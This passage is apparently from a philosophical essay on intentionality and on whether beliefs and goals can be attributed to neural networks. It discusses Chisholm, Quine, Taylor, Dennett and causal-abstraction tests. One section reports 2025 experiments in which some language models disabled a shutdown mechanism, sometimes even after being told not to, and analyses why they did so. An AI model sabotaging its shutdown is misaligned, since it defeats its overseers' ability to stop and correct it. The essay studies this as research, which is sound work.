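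Still, Chisholm's argument is weaker than it looks, because the definitions he criticised relied on outward behaviour and signs, whereas researchers can also examine a network's inner states. A theory of content such as the function theory sets a condition on those states and their history without using intentional terms. Such a theory doesn't have to be a translation. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, which nobody could have learned by studying the meaning of the word "water". Beliefs could likewise turn out to be mechanical states with a certain history, even if no sentence about belief can be translated into mechanical terms.

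Sanford (1997), in *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The more interesting one is that no psychological intentional sentence is equivalent to a non-intentional one. Sanford says the thesis seems to make psychology conceptually independent of physics but does not imply dualism (quoted in Corazzon's online *Theory and History of Ontology*).

The thesis may also owe more to Chisholm than to Brentano. Fréchette argues in *Brentano's Thesis (Revisited)* that Brentano mainly wanted to identify what sensing, judging and desiring have in common. He would have rejected reduction, but arguing against it was not his main aim.

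### Quine's opposite conclusion

In 1960 W. V. Quine accepted that intentional language could not be reduced, and he took this to show that such language has no basis and that a science of intention would be empty. In the passage Fréchette quotes, Quine says one could instead take it to show that we need an independent science of intention.

Quine's reason was that translation is indeterminate. A linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past might translate it as "rabbit" or as "rabbit part". Quine thought that two complete translations of a language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. If so, there is no fact about which translation is right, or about which report of the speakers' beliefs is right.

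The failure to translate talk of beliefs and goals into mechanical terms does not by itself show that beliefs and goals lie beyond physics, or that such talk is about nothing. Nobody can translate "the pound fell today" into a sentence about atoms, yet we don't draw either conclusion about currencies. We keep economists' vocabulary because it helps us explain and predict things, so we should ask whether talk of beliefs and goals is useful in the same way.

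### What a goal requires

Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) defended explanation by purpose against behaviourist psychologists, who wanted to explain behaviour without reference to goals. Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, quotes Taylor's formula that an event B has a purposive explanation if it happened because the situation S required B for the goal G to come about. For human action, Taylor added that S must require B in the agent's view.

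Taylor thought purposive explanations were causal and testable. But he thought that explanations come in levels, with deeper ones accounting for shallower ones. The important question for him was whether the most basic explanation of behaviour refers to purposes. If a law that does not refer to goals explains why the purposive explanation works, then the purposive explanation is not the most basic one.

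Training seems to fit Taylor's formula. In an example from the first section, a sigmoid unit's output was 0.70, its target was 1, and one of its weights rose from 0.3 to about 0.34. We could say that the weight rose because this was required to bring the output closer to the target. But a more basic explanation is that the program multiplied the learning rate, the input and the error signal.

The two explanations can also lead to different predictions. If the unit's output had been 0.001, it would have needed to change much more to meet the goal, so someone who knew only the goal would have predicted a larger change in the weights. But the error signal would have been 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, compared with about 0.063 before. With the same inputs, the weights would have changed only about one-sixtieth as much. Engineers who know the formula can avoid such small changes by measuring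 the error differently.

A trained network is a separate case, because its weights no longer change. Taylor's formula would apply to it if it did whatever its goal required, even in unfamiliar situations. The network that fires for grass does not do what the goal of detecting dogs requires, because it also fires when shown an empty lawn.

*Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (2022) applies Taylor's analysis to operant conditioning, in which an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action because of the action's results. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had claimed that operant conditioning is where purpose belongs in psychology, and the analysis gives his claim fairly limited support. But an action that was rewarded in the past may not be what the goal requires now. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and we change the lever so that it locks the food away, a purposive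 explanation predicts that the rat will stop pressing as soon as it understands the change, whereas an explanation by past reward predicts that it will keep pressing for a while. Training a language model by reward is similar to operant conditioning, and we can test a model for goals by changing its circumstances in the same way.

In 1967 the physiologist Denis Noble raised a different objection to Taylor, which he recounts in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (2022). Noble objected that Taylor's position seemed to require differences in behaviour with no corresponding difference in the nervous system. Taylor answered that every item of behaviour could have its own neural state, and yet only the series of behaviours might form an explanatory pattern, because the series of neural states looked disordered. Noble replied that the dispute had then become conceptual rather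 than empirical.

A network has no gap, since its output can't differ unless its inputs, its weights or the random numbers differ. But Taylor's reply leaves researchers something to investigate. They can look for order in a network's inner states, and they sometimes find it, as in the network that adds by rotation. They can also measure how well attributing goals to a system predicts its behaviour.

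### The intentional stance

*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes Daniel Dennett's three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we calculate its future from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. According to Dennett, being a true believer is just being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance.

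This criterion would be too broad if it did not require the attribution to be useful. Dennett joked that we could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we could already predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict the stock market by tracking every particle on Wall Street. He thought that if they never saw the brokers as people with beliefs and desires, they would miss patterns that are really there. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he said that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. Suppose a row of 1,000 squares alternates between black and white with 10 exceptions. A complete list takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule takes a few bits and giving the position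 of each exception takes 10, for a total of just over 100, so the pattern is real even though the rule is sometimes wrong.

A short description can still explain very little, so attributing beliefs and goals should also help us predict things that would be harder to predict otherwise.

Attributing beliefs and goals to a thermostat adds very little. We can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, so it turns on the heating. But "it turns on the heating below 20 degrees" is just as short and gives the same predictions. If the sensor sticks, the design stance is better, because someone who knows how the sensor works can predict what will happen next.

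Attributing beliefs and goals to a chess program can help us predict its moves without following its calculations. Suppose it has 32 legal moves and its opponent is threatening its queen. Picking out one of 32 moves takes 5 bits of information. If we assume that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat, we might narrow the choice to two moves, which leaves 1 bit, so we have gained 4. The same reasoning works for programs that share no code. But it sometimes fails when a program looks only a fixed number of moves ahead, because the program may give up pieces just to push an unavoidable loss beyond the point where it stops looking. A programmer could predict this from the design, while someone who assumed that the program was rational would not.

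### Goals attributed to language models

We can easily make correct predictions about a language model by attributing a goal to it, without testing whether the attribution is right. If we assume that a model is trying to answer our questions, we will correctly predict "Paris" when we ask for the capital of France. But we would predict the same word if we assumed that the model continues text the way its training examples did. Models can also play characters with different goals, so a goal that explains one conversation may not help us predict the next. Attributing a goal to a model is worth making only if it lets us correctly predict the model's behaviour in settings that differ from those in which we made the attribution.

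One such test concerned shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple problems and told them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism. An observer could attribute this to a desire to survive, or to a desire to finish the task combined with uncertainty about which instruction mattered more. If the second explanation is right, the sabotage should stop when the instructions clearly put shutdown first. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind clarified the instructions in this way, and the models they tested no longer sabotaged the shutdown.

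Here, attributing one goal predicted the models' behaviour better than attributing the other. In later experiments by Palisade, however, some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to, and how often they did so depended on the wording. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their own instructions, which usually take priority over the user's. Neither attribution would have led us to expect this effect of the system prompt.

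In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tested a more general assumption of the intentional stance, that an agent will use its abilities to pursue its goals. They measured models' abilities on subtasks, estimated how well each model would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. For example, if the subtasks implied a success rate of 80 per cent and the model managed 60, a lack of ability would not explain the shortfall. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only moderately, but each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks.

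These results suggest that attributing goals to the models of 2025 helped somewhat to predict their behaviour, but less than it does for a good chess program. The consistency that Everitt and colleagues found is useful because we can allow for a model's typical shortfall when we predict what it will do. The tests covered few kinds of situation, so we can't tell from them whether a model has goals that last from one conversation to another.

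### Descriptions that hold within limits

Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that we should expect such failures, because symbolic laws are only approximately true of networks. He compared them to Newton's laws, which work well for cricket balls but break down for electrons. A smooth version of the second hidden unit in the exactly-one network shows how. Suppose we multiply the total x1 + x2 − 1.5 by 10 and pass the result through a sigmoid:

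| x1 | x2 | Unit's activation | "It fires when both inputs are on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.993 | Nearly exact |
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 | Nearly exact |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | No prediction |

The rule works for clear inputs, but the third row requires the equation. Similarly, we might predict what a model will do in ordinary conversations from its apparent goals, but need to examine the mechanism when a prompt is strange. This is a reason to keep both descriptions, as engineers do when they use Newton's laws for bridges and quantum mechanics for transistors.

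beim Graben tries to say more exactly when an intentional description applies. His main example is a physics experiment in which tiny nickel spheres floated on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains, and the chains joined into snakes. When a snake picked up a plastic bead as a head, it swam about collecting loose spheres, and it got faster as it grew. Observers found it hard not to call the snake a hungry predator, even though physicists could explain its motion by mechanics, electromagnetism and the equations for fluids.

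Beim Graben holds that the lower-level laws are necessary but not sufficient for the higher-level description. The context must also supply conditions that keep the higher-level pattern stable, which for the snakes include the magnetic field and the depth of the water. He calls this contextual emergence, which is weaker than emergence in Broad's sense. The field and the water are physical too, and if we include them in the lower-level description, the snakes' behaviour may well follow from it.

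Beim Graben then proposes two further conditions. A system counts as intentional if it behaves rationally, by which he means that it gets rid of the energy its surroundings supply by the most efficient available path. An intentional system counts as a true believer if the attribution of beliefs still holds when the observer changes. It must be able to attribute beliefs to itself, and if an observer can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, it must be able to predict the observer's behaviour in the same way.

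The condition about energy fits a heated fluid better than a computer. A chess program's processor gives off heat whichever move it chooses, so efficient heat loss doesn't explain why it protects its queen. The condition about observers is also doubtful. A dog may well believe that there is food in its bowl without attributing beliefs to itself, and a language model can write about its own beliefs and the user's whether or not it has beliefs. But the general demand for stability is sensible. If a goal seems to disappear when we reword an instruction, we have probably described the effect of that prompt rather than a lasting feature of the model.

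### One description for many mechanisms

Even a complete mechanical account of one network leaves out what that network has in common with networks that work differently. The two networks that compute exclusive or are wired differently, but both register that exactly one input is on. Philosophers call such a state multiply realisable, meaning that different mechanisms can produce it.

McGrath and Russin accept that a type of mental state can't be identical to a type of physical state, but they deny that this means psychologists can ignore the mechanism. The mechanism may offer clues, as the matching shapes of the pawns do in chess.

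We could understand every part of a chess program and still find it useful to say that it wants to protect its queen. The same description applies to thousands of other programs and to human players. Someone with a separate mechanical account of each player would have to notice what the accounts had in common and then need a term for it.

Kim's exclusion argument seems to leave beliefs and goals no causal role in a model's answers, since patterns of activation are enough to cause those answers. Even if a belief is identical with such a pattern on each occasion, we can still ask whether the pattern caused the answer because it was a belief of that type, or only because it had those particular activation values.

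Stephen Yablo gave an example in 1992. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet colour was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. It is therefore more informative to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet.

The exactly-one network is similar. Suppose x1 is on, x2 is off and the lamp is lit. That combination is enough to light the lamp, but the opposite combination would light it too. If we say the lamp is lit because exactly one input is on, we also identify which changes would turn it off. The general fact has no causal power beyond that of the particular combination, so Kim could accept all of this. We would still have good reason to mention the general fact in an explanation, and the same reasoning applies to beliefs if many different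 patterns of activation would have led to the same answer.

### Testing a description by swapping states

A high-level description can predict a network's outputs but misdescribe the steps that produce them, as a transcoder can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too.

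Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a formal test for matching steps in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we think that it first adds x and y, stores the result in a hidden state A, and then adds z. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and on 5, 4 and 9, which gives 18. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the value of A with its value from the other run. If we are right about A, the network should now add 9 and 3 and answer 12. Other possibilities give different answers:

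| What A holds | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 | 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 13 | 14 |
| x + y + z | 18 | 18 |
| Something the network doesn't use | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and count how often the description correctly predicts the output. If the prediction is always right, they call the description a causal abstraction of the network. The experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" followed the same logic, although it swapped two concepts within one run.

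We could test a description in terms of beliefs and goals the same way. In one run, an agent in a simulated room opens a drawer. It seems to want a key and to believe that the key is in the drawer and a coin is in a jar. In a second run, it seems to want the coin. If we copy only the supposed goal from the second run into the first, the agent should open the jar. If we instead copy only the supposed beliefs from a run in which the key was in a box, it should open the box. If both predictions came true in many rooms, the mechanical account would confirm the description in terms of beliefs and goals, and we would have no reason to eliminate that description. The beliefs and goals would also be separate causes, as Ramsey and colleagues required.

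The test's reliability depends on how we match the description to the network. Researchers usually search for a direction in activation space that represents x + y, which can make the test too easy to pass. Suppose two hidden units merely store x and y, and the network adds all three numbers at the last step. We can redescribe the stored pair (1, 2) by its sum and difference, 3 and −1. If we replace the sum with 9 from the other run and keep the difference, the stored numbers become 4 and 5. The network adds these to the third number, 3, and answers 12 as predicted, although it had not added x and y when we made the swap.

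More flexible redescriptions make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow any redescription at all, then under reasonable assumptions we can match any network to any algorithm. They also perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a task the models couldn't do. The redescription itself was performing the computation that researchers would have attributed to the model.

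This problem is close to Quine's complaint that too many translations fit the same evidence. Researchers can reduce it by limiting how complicated the redescription may be, fixing the redescription before they test it on new inputs, and checking whether rival descriptions pass just as easily. A belief-and-goal description that passed under those limits while its rivals failed would have much better support than one that merely fitted a model's answers.

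### Content that depends on more than the parts

Swapping states can't fully establish what they mean. According to what philosophers call externalism, a state's content depends partly on things outside the system, such as what it responded to during training. If one network learned from records of noughts and crosses, and another, identical to it, learned from matching records of the number game, their states could then be about different things. We couldn't tell which network was which by examining their parts.

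Externalism does not imply that a network's content is irreducible. Two patches of red skin could be exactly alike even though only one is a sunburn, because only one came from exposure to the sun. Examining the skin alone would not reveal the difference. But being a sunburn depends on the skin cells and what happened to them, and nobody thinks it emerges mysteriously from the cells. If externalism is right, a network's content similarly depends on its parts together with its history or surroundings. The content would be emergent in Broad's sense only if it did not follow even from all of those facts.

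Externalism makes it harder to explain behaviour by content. The two networks would produce the same outputs for the same inputs, so the difference in content can't explain any difference in what they do next. A full account of the weights and inputs is enough to explain why a network produces a certain letter. But to explain why that letter was the right one, or why the network developed the state that produced it, we also need to know which game the records came from.

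Biologists face the same two kinds of question. As Noble recounts, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed equations for how an impulse travels along the squid's giant nerve fibre, which the zoologist J. Z. Young had discovered. Young thought their equations were at too low a level to explain what the fibre was for. Squid have it because it helps them escape quickly from predators, and nobody could learn that from the equations alone. Ayers argues more generally that behaviourist and intentional explanations are compatible because they suit different questions.

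A mechanical account of a network could therefore replace talk of content for someone who only wanted to predict the network's output. To replace it for someone who wanted to know whether the output was correct, the account would also have to cover the network's history and the part of the world that its states were tracking.
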